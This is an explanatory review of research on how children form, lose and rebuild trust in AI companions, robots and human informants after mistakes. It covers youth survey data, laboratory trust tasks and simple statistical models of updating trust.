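# How Children Calibrate and Rebuild Trust in AI Companions After Failures

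## Trust, trustworthiness and AI companions: the basic notions

Children learn much of what they know from what others tell them, and they have to decide whom to believe. Some of those others are now machines. Suppose a six-year-old asks a talking toy how many legs a spider has, and the toy answers six. She knows there are eight because she counted them at school. She then asks what whales eat, which she does not know, and the toy answers in the same cheerful voice. She cannot check this answer, so she can judge it only by the toy's mistake about spiders, anything it got right earlier, and her feelings about the toy.

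Developmental psychologists have studied decisions of this kind for more than two decades, mostly with a person instead of a toy. Researchers in human–computer interaction came to the subject through work on adults and automated systems. The two groups do not always mean the same thing by "trust". Their experiments also differ from the cases that worry parents and regulators most. A typical session lasts ten or twenty minutes and involves a child aged three to nine, whereas the most serious reported harms concern adolescents who talked with chatbots for a long time.

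### AI companions and who uses them

An AI companion is a chatbot, app, toy or robot that a child talks to repeatedly as a friend or confidant. This definition depends on how the child uses the product, so it includes a general chatbot once a child confides in it, but not a product sold as a digital friend if the child only uses it to check spellings. Others define the term by the type of product. Michael Robb of Common Sense Media, a US organisation that advises families on media, describes companions as "digital friends or characters" that a person can text or talk with at any time, and distinguishes them from ordinary assistants, which mainly answer questions or do tasks.

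Estimates of how many teenagers use AI companions vary a good deal with the definition. In Common Sense Media's 2025 survey of US teenagers, *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions*, 72% had used a companion at least once. Only about a third had used one for social interaction or relationships, a category that included friendship and emotional support but also role-play and conversation practice.

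The broadest recent figures come from a survey that Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital published on 17 November 2026. Gallup questioned 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries between 28 May and 21 August, as Antipov reported in *Алгоритм выслушает, но не спасёт* (2026). Of these, 82% had used AI to look up information, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, describes the last group only as having used AI "as a companion", while Antipov describes the use as friendly conversation. Both descriptions could include people who never came back or confided anything, so the share with a companion in the narrower sense is probably below a third.

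In most countries, these users were more likely to rate their AI companionship as medium than as high or low, though nearly half of the Australians rated it highly and only 12% of the Poles did. Users of companions also reported more loneliness, but Gallup's researchers could not tell whether the loneliness or the use came first. More important for this report, many of the respondents were adults, and all were at least nine years older than the child with the toy.

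### Believing, confiding, relying and liking

A child may return to a companion every day for quite different reasons. *Epistemic trust* is willingness to accept what a source, whether a person or a thing, says as true. *Relational trust* is willingness to confide in someone and to count on their goodwill and promises. *Reliance* is acting on the companion's answers or making it part of the day, whatever the child thinks of it. *Liking* is enjoying its company.

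Any two of these can occur separately. A ten-year-old may believe what a homework chatbot tells him about the capital of Mongolia but never tell it that his classmates bully him, because he does not know who reads the conversation. He has epistemic trust without relational trust. On the night before a deadline, he may copy its answers while suspecting that several are wrong, which is reliance without belief. A teenager who types her worries into an app at two in the morning because nobody else is awake, but changes all the names in case the company keeps the text, relies on the app without trusting its discretion. Liking is also separate from trust and reliance. A small boy can adore a talking dinosaur for its absurd facts but check every one with his mother. He can also enjoy a game against a pirate character that cheats without expecting it to keep its promises. Many children rely on a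 reading app they dislike, opening it each afternoon because it gets them through the chapter.

Survey questions tend to measure only one of these at a time, and readers can easily mistake it for another. The Christian youth organisation Young Life surveyed adolescents and young adults in 11 countries. Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026) reports that more than a third had an AI companion, and that most of that group found it easier to confide in than some of their friends or relatives. This is imperfect evidence of relational trust, since a person may find it easy to tell a machine something simply because no one is there to be shocked. A 2026 census of US children aged 9 to 17 measured reliance more directly. Zimmermann's *New youth research identifies signs of AI dependency* reports that 80% of the children said a month without AI would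 not be hard, while 42% of the daily users said it would be tough. Neither answer shows how much a child believes what AI tells her.

Why a child trusts a source is a separate question from what she trusts it with. Di Dio, Manzi and colleagues (2020), in *Shall I Trust You?*, distinguish trust based on objective evidence from an emotional attitude towards a partner that is partly independent of evidence. Both can contribute to the same belief. The six-year-old may accept the answer about whales because the toy has usually been right about animals, or because she is attached to the toy and sleeps with it under her arm.

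### Calibrated trust

Whether the child ought to trust the toy depends on its *trustworthiness*, meaning how reliable, honest and safe it actually is, whatever she thinks. Ragone, Buono and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Do Children Trust AI, and Should They?*, defining trustworthiness as the system's actual qualities and trust as the child's perception of them. A friendlier voice can raise her trust without changing those qualities, and a software update can make the toy more trustworthy without changing how much she trusts it.

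*Calibrated trust* is trust that matches the source's trustworthiness and changes with it. *Overtrust* is trusting a source more than its trustworthiness warrants, and *undertrust* is trusting it less. Ragone and colleagues give the examples of children who take a conversational agent's incorrect answers as true, which is overtrust, and children who drop an AI tool after a single error although it was helping them learn, which is undertrust. A child can do both with the same device if it is reliable about animals but not about sums and she trusts all its answers equally.

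How far one mistake should lower her trust depends heavily on what came before, as a simplified calculation shows. The calculation assumes that there are only two kinds of talking toy, good ones that answer correctly 95% of the time and bad ones that manage 50%, and that the child starts with no idea which kind she has. A wrong answer is then ten times as likely from a bad toy as from a good one (50% against 5%). If the spider was the toy's very first answer, the probability that it is a good toy falls from 50% to about 9%, and she should expect its next answer to be right only 54% of the time. If ten correct answers came before the spider, the probability that the toy is good is still about 98% after the mistake, and she should expect its next answer to be right 94% of the time. So a child who gives up on a toy after one error may be undertrusting it, or may be behaving very sensibly.

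Some children are readier than others to trust technology before they have met a particular device. Ragone and colleagues call this tendency dispositional trust and distinguish it from the judgment a child forms after using a system. A child can check a toy's accuracy only on questions whose answers she already knows, and must then use that record to decide how far to trust it on questions she cannot answer herself. Relational trust is harder to calibrate, because a child almost never sees who reads a conversation or what happens to it afterwards, so she cannot track how discreet the toy has been.

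### Three laboratory tasks

The *two-source task* reproduces that step from known answers to unknown ones. A child watches one speaker name familiar objects correctly and another name them incorrectly. In the version used with 42 five-year-olds in *Retrospective inferences in selective trust* (Schütte, Mani and Behne, 2020), the inaccurate speaker called a baby "a car" and an apple "a house". The child then sees two unfamiliar objects. Each speaker points to a different one and calls it by the same invented name, "the Toma". The experimenter checks that the child remembers who pointed to what, and asks which one is the Toma. The child doesn't know the answer herself, so if she picks the accurate speaker's object, she is presumably relying on that speaker's record. Psychologists call this *selective trust*, believing some sources more than others on the basis of cues such as past accuracy.

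A child who guesses between two objects picks the accurate speaker's object half the time, so one answer from one child is very weak evidence of trust. Even with four such questions, a guesser will side with the accurate speaker on three or more of them in 5 cases out of 16, which is why the findings nearly always concern groups. Schütte and colleagues also ran the task in reverse order, with the disagreement first and the speakers' records afterwards. Of the 37 children who then chose exactly one object, 29 chose the accurate speaker's. Guessing would produce 29 or more such choices in fewer than one in a thousand groups of that size. A result near half is much harder to interpret. Schütte and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment by Scofield and Behrend in which four-year-olds first learned a word from a speaker who turned out to be unreliable, and then heard an accurate speaker apply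 the word to a different object. Half of the children switched to the second object. Perhaps only those children had revised their trust, or perhaps all the children now regarded both objects as possible and were picking at random.

The task's main limitation for studying AI companions is that it measures a preference between two sources. Suppose a child thinks one speaker is right 95% of the time and the other 70%. She will side with the more accurate speaker whenever they disagree, but if she is alone with the less accurate one, she will believe what she hears because 70% is still better than a guess. Her choice between the two therefore doesn't show that she would reject the worse source if it were the only one available, as it is for a six-year-old at home with one AI toy. It also doesn't show whether she was drawn to the accurate speaker or put off by the inaccurate one, unless the experimenter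 adds a third speaker with no track record.

The *single-source task* uses only one speaker. An adult hides a sticker under one of two cups, the speaker tells the child where it is, and the child looks under one cup. The speaker is wrong in every round. Chance is again one half, but here scores both above and below chance are informative. A child who always follows the speaker's directions still believes the speaker, or at least obeys. A child who follows them in about half the rounds may be ignoring the speaker and guessing. A child who never follows them has worked out that the sticker is always under the other cup. Adding a third cup separates rejection from this kind of reversal, because a child who rejects the speaker's cup must then guess between the other two.

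The sticker task does not show why a child chooses a particular cup. A young child may doubt what an adult has said and still find it hard not to reach for the cup the adult named, or may think it rude to contradict the adult. The task can therefore make children look more credulous than they are. It also does not show whether the child thinks the speaker is ignorant or trying to trick her, unless the experimenter designs it to.

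Di Dio and colleagues used a related task with 94 Italian children aged three to nine, who played with either a person or a small humanoid robot called NAO. In each round, the partner guessed which of two boxes hid a doll, and then the child guessed. The partner guessed correctly in the first phase, wrongly in the second and correctly again in the third, so that the researchers could watch trust form, collapse and recover. They took three consecutive rounds of following the partner as a sign of trust and three of not following as a sign of mistrust, with at most ten rounds per phase. This criterion is lenient, because a child choosing boxes at random would produce such a run within ten rounds about 51% of the time. The researchers compared how many rounds children needed, which is more informative. The partner only appeared to guess, since the researchers had fixed the doll's position and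 had told the person, or programmed the robot, which box to choose. The children didn't know this, and saw a partner who had no better view of the hiding than they had. Following such a partner shows a willingness to go along with what looks like a lucky streak, and it is debatable how similar that is to believing someone who seems to know.

Both of these tasks concern information, while the *repeated trust game*, from experimental economics, concerns goodwill. A child receives, say, four stickers and may hand any number of them to a partner. The experimenter triples whatever she hands over, and the partner decides how many to give back. If she hands over two, the partner holds six. She then finishes with five if the partner returns three, or two if the partner returns none. Then they play again. If the partner kept everything, the number of stickers she risks in the next round shows how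 much trust she has lost, and later rounds show whether it returns. An experimenter can also have the partner promise a fair share beforehand and then break the promise.

This is the closest of the three tasks to relational trust, but a child who is generous or likes to see stickers multiply will look trusting in it, and a child who dislikes risk will look suspicious. Offering half the stickers is also not a natural benchmark for trust, because a child who picked a number from zero to four at random would hand over two on average, which could easily be mistaken for moderate trust. Experimenters therefore have to track how each child's offers change from round to round, or compare them with offers in a game where a dice roll determines what comes back. Offers to a robot or chatbot are harder still to interpret, because a child may reasonably wonder why a machine would want stickers.

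## How children learn from a source's record of right and wrong answers

In the usual two-source task, one speaker names every familiar object correctly and the other gets every one wrong. Real sources are usually right about some things and wrong about others. A grandfather who knows all about birds may get the bus times wrong, and a talking toy may give ten right answers and then say a spider has six legs. Researchers have therefore given speakers mixed records and looked at whom children believe afterwards. Almost all the children in these studies were under eight. The speakers were people or puppets, so whether children treat a machine's mistakes the same way is a separate question.

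### Two imperfect speakers

In *Preschoolers Monitor the Relative Accuracy of Informants*, Pasquini, Corriveau and colleagues (2007) showed three- and four-year-olds films in which two women each named four familiar objects. The films covered four combinations of accuracy. In one, the better speaker got all four names right and the worse speaker got none. In the others, the better speaker got one wrong, the worse speaker got one right, or both. The women then gave different invented names to four things the children had never seen, such as a sprinkler attachment, and the children said which name they thought was correct. The first experiment tested 40 children on three of the combinations. The second tested 52 children on one of those three and on the fourth. The table shows how often children chose the better speaker's name. Guessing would produce 50%.

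| Familiar objects named correctly (better speaker v worse) | Three-year-olds | Four-year-olds |
|---|---|---|
| 100% v 0% | 67% | 88% |
| 100% v 25% | 68% | 80% |
| 75% v 0%, first experiment | 50% | 80% |
| 75% v 0%, second experiment | 55% | 69% |
| 75% v 25% | 51% | 62% |

Three-year-olds preferred the more accurate speaker only when she had made no errors, while four-year-olds preferred her in every pairing. Pasquini and colleagues suggest that three-year-olds trust everyone at first and stop trusting a speaker after a single error, so they have no reason to choose between two speakers who have both made one. Some children's answers fit this explanation. When asked which woman was not very good at answering, they said both. But when the scores were 75% and 25%, three-year-olds did better than chance on direct questions about how good each woman had been, yet still chose between the new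 names at random. This result does not fit, and Pasquini and colleagues had no explanation for it.

The four-year-olds' success in that last pairing was also weaker than the main result suggests. They accepted the better speaker's names 62% of the time, but when the experimenter asked beforehand which woman they would like to consult, they picked her only 53% of the time, no better than chance.

The design cannot show whether the four-year-olds were tracking the number of a speaker's errors or the proportion. Every speaker named four objects, so the one with more errors also had the higher proportion of errors. Pasquini and colleagues proposed separating the two by comparing a speaker who is wrong four times out of eight with one who is wrong four times out of four. A child who only counts errors would judge them equally unreliable.

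Children's preference for a more accurate speaker can last at least a week. In *Preschoolers continue to trust a more accurate informant 1 week after exposure*, Corriveau and Harris (2009) gave 44 children about two minutes with one speaker who was always right and one who was always wrong, then tested them immediately, a day later and a week later. Three-year-olds accepted the accurate speaker's new names 78% of the time at first, 71% after a day and 67% after a week, and four-year-olds did so 80%, 83% and 78% of the time. The children were asked at every session who had been better, which might have helped them remember, so in a second experiment Corriveau and Harris asked only at the end. After a week the preference was still 70% among three-year-olds and 80% among four-year-olds. None of the children saw the two women between sessions, so the experiments did not test how a first record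 holds up when a child talks to the same source every day.

### One speaker, one mistake

The best evidence for that position comes from *Preschoolers continually adjust their epistemic trust based on an informant's ongoing accuracy* (Ronfard and Lane, 2018), a study of 120 children aged four to seven, most of them visitors to a science museum in Boston. On film, a woman called Tracy looked into two cups and said which one held a sticker. The child chose a cup and then saw what was in both. Tracy was right in three of the four rounds, and the researchers randomly assigned each child to see her false claim in round 1, 2 or 3. A second woman on the film, Lynn, always took Tracy's advice, so Tracy had someone to apologise to whatever the child had chosen. Because children may feel awkward about contradicting an adult, the experimenter told them at the start that they could pick Tracy's cup or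 the other one.

Ronfard and Lane report odds, which are converted to percentages here. In round 1, before the children had any evidence of Tracy's accuracy, 68% chose the cup she named. Among the 39 who then saw that she was wrong, only 26% followed her in round 2. She was right from then on, and the share who followed her rose to 46% in round 3 and, after two correct claims, to 67% in round 4, about the same as the whole sample in round 1.

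The lowest figure, 26%, is well below chance, so many of these children evidently took Tracy's claim as a sign that the sticker was in the other cup, a strong conclusion to draw from a single error.

A later mistake put the children off much less. When Tracy was wrong in round 2, after one correct claim, 51% of the children followed her in round 3 and 69% in round 4. When she was wrong in round 3, after two correct claims, 86% followed her in round 4, compared with 90% just before the error. Ideally, the child with the talking toy would respond the same way, giving little weight to its mistake about spiders if it had already given ten right answers.

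These children were less credulous than younger ones in similar games. Ronfard and Lane cite experiments by Jaswal and by Vanderbilt in which three- and four-year-olds kept following a lone speaker after several false claims in a row. The three-year-olds in the naming films, by contrast, seemed to trust a speaker less after a single mistake. But a slight doubt can decide a choice between two speakers without being enough to make a child reject the only advice she has. Ronfard and Lane's children may also have been more willing to reject advice because they were allowed to choose the other cup.

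Ronfard and Lane also tested whether an apology would help. After the false claim, 63 of the children saw Tracy look up and say "I'm really sorry. I made a mistake", and the other 57 saw her look up and say nothing. The odds that a child attributed the false claim to a mistake, rather than to something Tracy had done on purpose, were nearly seven times higher with the apology. But the apology had no detectable effect on whether children followed her in either the next round or the last one.

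That null result is imprecise, since the estimate for the next round is compatible with an apology that cut the odds of following Tracy by two-thirds or one that nearly doubled them. Tracy also apologised to Lynn, not to the child, and gave no reason for her error. Ronfard and Lane suggest that "I couldn't see the sticker" might have worked better, because the child would then know whether to expect the problem again. But the children may have been right to disregard a bare "sorry", since it gave them no information about where the next sticker was.

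The children's ratings of how nice and how smart Tracy was also dipped after her error, most of all among the older children, but had recovered by the end. Neither these ratings nor the children's views of her intentions explained the effect of her record on their choices. Children who thought she was smarter followed her more only in the last round, when every child had seen her make two correct claims and one false one.

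### Three ways of keeping score

Ronfard and Lane compare three strategies that could explain such choices. A child might *count errors*, trusting Tracy equally after one mistake whether Tracy has made one claim or three. The child might instead *track the proportion of errors*, trusting Tracy more after one mistake in three claims than after one in two, but no more after two correct claims than after one or none, because the proportion wrong is zero each time. Or the child might *use all the data*, trusting Tracy more after each correct claim and less after each false one.

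A standard formula from statistics, the rule of succession, makes the last strategy precise, although Ronfard and Lane did not fit it themselves. It estimates the probability that the next claim will be correct as

(1 + correct claims) / (2 + total claims).

In effect, the child starts as though she had already seen one right answer and one wrong one, then adds what she observes. After a single wrong claim, the estimate is (1 + 0) / (2 + 1), or 0.33. One error in two claims gives 2/4, or 0.50, and one in three gives 3/5, or 0.60. Two correct claims with no errors give 3/4, or 0.75, while a single correct claim gives 0.67 because one success is weaker evidence than two.

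| Tracy's record so far | Errors | Proportion wrong | Estimate from the rule | Children who followed her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No claims yet | 0 | none to judge | 0.50 | 68% |
| One wrong | 1 | 100% | 0.33 | 26% |
| One right | 0 | 0% | 0.67 | 79% |
| One right, one wrong | 1 | 50% | 0.50 | 49% |
| Two right | 0 | 0% | 0.75 | 90% |
| Two right, one wrong | 1 | 33% | 0.60 | 74% |

Trust in the three records with one error was 26%, 49% and 74%, but it should have been equal if children were only counting errors. Tracking the proportion of correct answers would explain these differences, but not the rise in trust from 68% to 90% as Tracy's flawless record grew. The evidence for that rise is weaker. The step from no claims to one correct claim could be chance, and only the full rise to two correct claims is statistically clear. Children were also in their third round by the time Tracy had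 made two correct claims, so some of the increase may have come from getting used to the game.

The rule ranks the six records in the same order as the children did, except that it ties a speaker with no record and a speaker with one right answer and one wrong. The children followed Tracy 68% of the time when she had no record but only 49% when she had one right answer and one wrong, so they began with a better opinion of her than the rule predicts.

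Their trust also swung further than the rule's estimates, falling to 26% where the rule gives 0.33 and rising to 90% where it gives 0.75. This comparison is rougher, because the rule estimates the probability that a speaker is right, while the percentages are the share of children who followed her. The two should match only if children follow a speaker about as often as they expect her to be right. A child who wanted stickers and put Tracy's chances of being right at 0.60 would choose her cup every time, not just 60% of the time.

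On that assumption, a small change brings the rule much closer to the six results. If the child's initial opinion is favourable but counts for less than one real observation, the formula might become (0.5 + correct) / (0.75 + total). Going down the table, this gives 67%, 29%, 86%, 55%, 91% and 67%. The two added numbers were chosen afterwards to fit the results, so the match proves very little, but it is believable that a child would give a new speaker the benefit of the doubt and change her mind quickly. Ronfard and Lane concede that children might instead switch between two simpler methods, counting correct answers until a speaker errs and tracking proportions after that. They think a single method is more likely, since it is unclear how a child would transfer her tally from one method to the other.

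Neither version of the rule depends on the order of the answers. Under the original rule, two right answers and one wrong give 0.60 no matter when the error came. Ronfard and Lane could test whether order matters in round 4, when all the children had seen the same totals of right and wrong answers. The share who followed Tracy was 67% if she had erred in round 1, 69% if in round 2 and 86% if in round 3. If a recent error were especially damaging, the last figure would have been the lowest. The differences were not statistically reliable without adjustment, and after adjustment for age, apology and the children's opinions of Tracy, only the difference between rounds 2 and 3 was. Ronfard and Lane conclude that timing had no robust effect, but with about 40 children in each group, they could easily have missed a moderate one.

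Ignoring the order of a source's right and wrong answers makes sense when the source stays the same, but much less when it changes. If a person has just learned to read a map, or a toy's maker has just replaced its software, even a long record of past answers may be a poor guide to the next one. The four rounds, all with one woman who did not change, cannot show whether children would discount older answers after such a change.

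### Association or inference

Children use a speaker's record of right and wrong answers, but there are different accounts of how they interpret it. In the simplest, the child doesn't think about the speaker's mind at all. Schütte and colleagues describe a version by the psychologist Cecilia Heyes, in which a speaker who says "ball" while the child is looking at a ball confirms what the child expects, whereas one who says "dog" repeatedly contradicts it. The child comes to pay more attention to the first speaker and therefore learns more from her. In the rival account, the child infers something about the speaker, such as that she doesn't know many words, and bases predictions on that.

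A person can learn to distrust a talking clock that is always wrong without wondering what the clock knows. If children judge people this way, by their record alone, they should easily apply the same habit to devices. If they instead reason about why a source erred, their trust in a device will depend heavily on what they think it can know.

Nurmsoo and Robinson (2009), in *Identifying unreliable informants*, looked for such reasoning by giving the inaccurate speaker an excuse. One speaker named familiar objects correctly, and the other named them wrongly while wearing a blindfold. The child could try on the blindfold, and the experimenter told her that the speaker could not see. Then the blindfold came off and the two speakers disagreed about a new object. Four- and five-year-olds accepted the accurate speaker's word 67% of the time, compared with 77% when the inaccurate speaker had been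 able to see throughout. The younger children showed a similar small gap. Both gaps suggest that children excused the blindfolded speaker's mistakes, but neither was large enough to rule out chance.

Children have good reason to prefer a speaker with a proven record to one whose ability is unknown. The second experiment removed that reason by having both speakers give wrong answers, with only one having the excuse of a blindfold. Among 148 children aged three to seven, no age group favoured the speaker who had worn the blindfold. Most six- and seven-year-olds understood the excuse, as 82% of them explained the earlier errors by saying that the speaker could not see. But they did not use it when choosing between the speakers, and picked the one who had been blindfolded in 47 of their 88 choices.

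The same researchers obtained the opposite result with a different game in the same year. In *Children’s Trust in Previously Inaccurate Informants Who Were Well or Poorly Informed* (Nurmsoo and Robinson, 2009), 67 children, nearly all between three and six, played with a monkey puppet at identifying a toy inside a tunnel. The possible toys differed either in colour, which a player had to see, or in hardness, which a player had to feel. The puppet was wrong three times in a row. For half the children, it had felt the toy when it needed to see it, or the reverse. For the rest, it had the right information and was wrong anyway. Each child then guessed twice without the necessary information, and each time the puppet, which now had that information, contradicted the child. Of the children whose puppet had earlier lacked the right information, 71% accepted its answer both times, compared with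 34% of those whose puppet had been wrong despite having it.

Children as young as three or four can take account of why a source went wrong, but they don't always do it. *When do children learn from unreliable speakers?* (Robinson and Nurmsoo, 2009) reports that 97 children aged three to five took into account whether a puppet had erred through a false belief or despite being fully informed. Nurmsoo and Robinson suggest that children may be stricter about words than about hidden toys, because a wrong word will keep misleading them while a wrong guess about one toy will not. Children may also excuse an error more readily when they have experienced its cause. Those in the tunnel game had felt a toy themselves and found that touch didn't reveal its colour, whereas those who saw someone with a scarf over their eyes had only watched this on a screen.

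Schütte and colleagues reversed the usual order of events to test whether an accurate record works only by drawing attention to a speaker. Five-year-olds learned which of two speakers had been accurate only after the two had disagreed, so the record could not have affected how closely they attended to her during the disagreement. Most still sided with the accurate speaker. They had looked at each speaker for an average of 28 seconds, and they made the same choice when the objects were shown on a sheet of paper without the speakers. Of the 29 children who chose correctly at first, 16 explained their choice by the speaker's reliability. Of the 25 children who gave no such explanation, 13 chose the accurate speaker's object, and 12 chose the inaccurate speaker's object, both objects or neither. The evidence for inference is therefore clearest in the children who could explain their reason.

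Yet much younger children show something similar. In *Knowing How You Know*, Dautriche, Goupil and colleagues (2020) showed 51 children aged about two and a half a film of a woman teaching two invented words. She then named familiar things either correctly or incorrectly. A man then used the new words while the researchers recorded where the children looked. Children who had seen the woman name things correctly looked at the right object 54% of the time. Those who had seen her misname things looked at it 47% of the time, no better than before they heard the word. Both groups recognised familiar words, so the wrong names had not simply confused them.

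The effect is small, and the researchers did not test the new words before the speaker revealed her reliability, so they had to assume that both groups had learned them. The reversed order counts against the version of the association explanation in which children never take in an unreliable speaker's words because they are attending to somebody else. It does not entirely rule out association, because seeing the woman again could have reminded children of the new words and led them to connect the later confusion with those words.

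Hermes, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) argue that children use both kinds of process. Young children often rely on crude rules of thumb, expecting nice people to be smart and knowledgeable people to be nice. But from age three they can also match the source to the task, asking someone good at naming toys for a name and someone good at mending them for a repair. This seems the most plausible reading of the evidence, including the puzzling contrast between the blindfold and the tunnel. A child may be able to reason about an error and still fall back on the fact that the speaker was wrong.

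### Age, and decisions with more at stake

Young children's preference for learning from accurate sources is well supported. *The role of epistemic and social characteristics in children's selective trust* (Tong, Wang and Danovitch, 2020) pooled 88 experiments from 51 studies of three- to six-year-olds. It found medium-to-large effects in favour of a knowledgeable source, conventionally about half to four-fifths of a standard deviation. Effects were in the same range for a source with positive social characteristics, so a good record is not the only thing that influences children's trust. *How Children Learn from Others* (Sobel and Finiasz, 2020) reviewed 63 papers on word learning, with 6,525 participants, and selective learning appeared to be present even in the youngest samples.

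Children get better with age at detecting finer differences in accuracy. *Are children's judgments of another's accuracy linked to their metacognitive confidence judgments?* combines four studies in which 374 children aged four to seven judged sources that differed in their degree of error. Four-year-olds identified the more accurate source 49% of the time, which is chance, compared with 62% for five-year-olds, 77% for six-year-olds and 88% for seven-year-olds. Four-year-olds' success with mixed records in the naming films therefore looks fragile. Being able to identify the better source also did not guarantee that children believed it. Even the seven-year-olds accepted its answers only 59% of the time.

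It is even harder to measure how well an individual child judges sources. *Savvy or haphazard?* compares three kinds of selective-learning task in 176 children aged three to six, and finds that performance on one mostly did not predict performance on another. Either the tasks draw on separate skills, or they measure each child too imprecisely to reveal a shared one. Either way, passing one task is not enough to show that a particular child is a good judge of sources.

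Losing a sticker is also a trivial consequence of misplaced trust. In *The impact of information accuracy on the selective trust of children*, Mou, Mu and colleagues (2025) used a situation that seemed more serious, in a Chinese kindergarten and with parents' consent. While a child was alone in a room, a stranger came in, played for a while and claimed to know the child's parents, giving either their real names or wrong ones. The stranger then invited the child out to a car to fetch a gift. One experiment used a woman as the stranger and the other used a man, with 60 children in each.

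Among five- and six-year-olds, 7 of 15 agreed to leave with the woman when she got the names right, and 1 of 15 when she got them wrong. For the man, the numbers were 4 when he was right and 1 when he was wrong, a difference that could easily be chance in groups so small. Accuracy had no reliable effect on three- and four-year-olds. Of these younger children, 11 of 16 left with the woman when she was right and 8 of 14 when she was wrong, while 7 of 15 left with the man when he was right and 11 of 15 when he was wrong.

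The older children checked a claim against what they knew and adjusted their trust, as the sticker game rewards children for doing. This protected them from a badly informed stranger, but nearly half were willing to go with a well-informed woman. A stranger can easily find out a parent's name, and knowing it isn't evidence of good intentions. A record of correct answers supports epistemic trust on similar questions, but these children used it to judge whether they would be safe with someone.

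The setting probably made the strangers seem safer than they would have on a street. Mou and colleagues note that children may have taken them for kindergarten staff, and that a flat refusal is impolite in traditional Chinese etiquette. They also found that children who knew not to go with strangers were much more likely to refuse. When the stranger was a man, all 34 children who refused had this knowledge, compared with 6 of the 23 who left with him and whose knowledge the researchers could classify. But the researchers based that classification partly on what children said after making their choice, and a child who has just refused to go with a stranger may more easily remember being taught not to.

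## Whether children treat a machine's errors like a person's

If children judged sources only by their accuracy, a robot that called a ball a chair would lose as much of their trust as a woman who made the same mistake. Several teams have tested this by giving a person and a machine the same record of right and wrong answers, nearly always with children under seven and with scripted robots or voice assistants. Research on older children and current chatbots has mostly asked which source children would rather consult, without showing them any errors. The results seem at first to conflict. Preschoolers readily stop believing an inaccurate machine, sometimes more readily than an inaccurate person, but studies without errors often find that children trust machines strongly and that older children trust them more.

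### The same mistakes from a person and a robot

In *Younger, not older, children trust an inaccurate human informant more*, Li and Yow (2024) gave 120 Singaporean children aged three to five a single source to learn from, either a woman or the small humanoid robot NAO. With no rival source, the children only had to decide whether to believe that one. The source first named familiar things, such as a ball or a book, correctly for some children and incorrectly for others, and then named things the children did not know. According to Asia Research News' *Robots versus humans*, the woman copied the robot's movements to keep the two comparable, and an experimenter beside the child asked the questions so that the child would not feel obliged to agree with the source.

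In Li and Yow's study, children accepted new names from an accurate robot about as readily as from an accurate woman. After errors, children above the median age of about four years and seven months distrusted the robot and the woman to a similar degree, while younger children distrusted the robot more. Each combination of age group, source (robot or woman) and record (accurate or inaccurate) had only about 15 children, and the data were collected in 2017 and 2018, years before current chatbots existed.

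A later experiment in China found a similar pattern. Geng, Zeng and Huang (2025), in *Living in a digital ecology*, randomly assigned 180 preschoolers to an accurate or inaccurate voice assistant, robot or person. Their average age was four years and one month, so most were as young as Li and Yow's younger group. The children trusted accurate voice assistants and robots and doubted inaccurate ones, but they generally trusted the person, even one who had been wrong.

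Young children's leniency towards people is odder in these results than their seeming harshness towards machines. An inaccurate robot deserves some distrust, and Li and Yow's younger children gave an accurate one full credit. The children in Jaswal's and Vanderbilt's games were similarly lenient towards a lone speaker. When a source's record is as clear-cut as in these studies, a four-year-old's trust may be better calibrated for a voice assistant than for an adult.

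It is less clear why children give people the benefit of the doubt. Geng and colleagues interviewed the children beforehand about their source's agency, or roughly its ability to think and act for itself. The answers helped explain differences in trust among children whose source was a voice assistant or a person, but the researchers report no such link for robots. Politeness could also contribute, even though an experimenter asked the questions.

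Three-year-olds hesitate to trust an accurate robot over an inaccurate person. In *People Do Not Always Know Best*, Baumann, Goldman and colleagues (2023) had a NAO robot name familiar objects correctly while a person named them incorrectly. Canadian three-year-olds then accepted new names from the two about equally, whereas five-year-olds preferred the robot's. In *Children Selectively Trust Informative Gestures from Non-Agentic Robots*, Goldman, Poulin-Dubois and Baumann (2026) found the same age difference when the sources gestured instead of speaking. Three-year-olds were sensitive to accuracy but reluctant to side with a robot against a person, while five-year-olds sided with the accurate robot even though it showed little sign of a mind.

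In the online study *When is it right for a robot to be wrong?* (Stower, Kappas and Sommer, 2024), 111 children aged three to six watched videos of a person and a robot. The study used three pairings, in which both were reliable, only the person was, or only the robot was. Children mostly accepted new names from whichever had been right before, and when both had been right they leaned towards the robot. The study had no pairing in which both were wrong, which would have shown most directly whose mistakes children forgive more easily.

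Dolan (2024), in *Young children are more likely to trust information from robots over humans*, reports a different age pattern. Younger children leaned towards the robot, while older children increasingly leaned towards the person, especially when the person was reliable. This may be partly because older children are better at identifying the reliable source, which in that case was the person. The appeal of an unfamiliar robot may also fade with age. Neither explanation accounts for the three-year-olds who hesitated to side with NAO. The studies also used different formats, robots and people, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

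Children in Stower and colleagues' study tended to say that an unreliable person had made errors on purpose, but not that a robot making the same errors had. They also generally favoured the robot as a friend, a teacher and someone to tell a secret to. Stower and colleagues conclude that a robot's mistake does not necessarily make a child less willing to spend time with it. A child could therefore stop believing a companion's answers but still like it and perhaps tell it secrets.

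In the doll-hiding game, Di Dio and colleagues found no substantial overall difference between children's trust in a robot and in a person, though both partners seemed only to be guessing.

### What failed to replicate with robots

In *What? That's Not a Chair!*, Geiskkovitch, Thiessen and colleagues (2019) tested whether the standard two-source task works when both sources are robots. They recruited 21 children from a Canadian daycare centre and could use the results of 17, all aged three to five. One NAO robot named four familiar objects correctly, and an identical one named them incorrectly. When both robots then used the same invented word for different unfamiliar objects, children chose the accurate robot's object 71% of the time, reliably more often than chance.

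In a harder version of the task, children's choices did not clearly show more trust in the accurate robot. Both robots called different objects a "gilly", and the experimenter then asked for the "cheena", a word that neither had used. A child who believes the accurate robot about the gilly should infer that the other object is the cheena. Preschoolers had made this inference with puppets in an earlier experiment by Birch and colleagues. With the robots, children chose the object that the accurate robot had called a gilly 43% of the time. This is below half, as the inference predicts, but well within the range of chance. The ten boys mostly chose as predicted and the seven girls mostly did the opposite, but the researchers looked for this difference only afterwards and treat it with caution.

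Geiskkovitch and colleagues suggest that the robots may have distracted the children, or that the children lost track of which was which, since the robots looked and sounded alike. An extra task between the two tests, in which the robots twice gave conflicting instructions about where to put a basket of toys, may also have interfered. The children split about evenly the first time. The second time, 13 of the 17 followed the robot that had been wrong about the names. Geiskkovitch and colleagues found neither result statistically reliable, although if each child had chosen at random, a split at least as uneven as 13 to 4 would occur in only about one in 20 groups.

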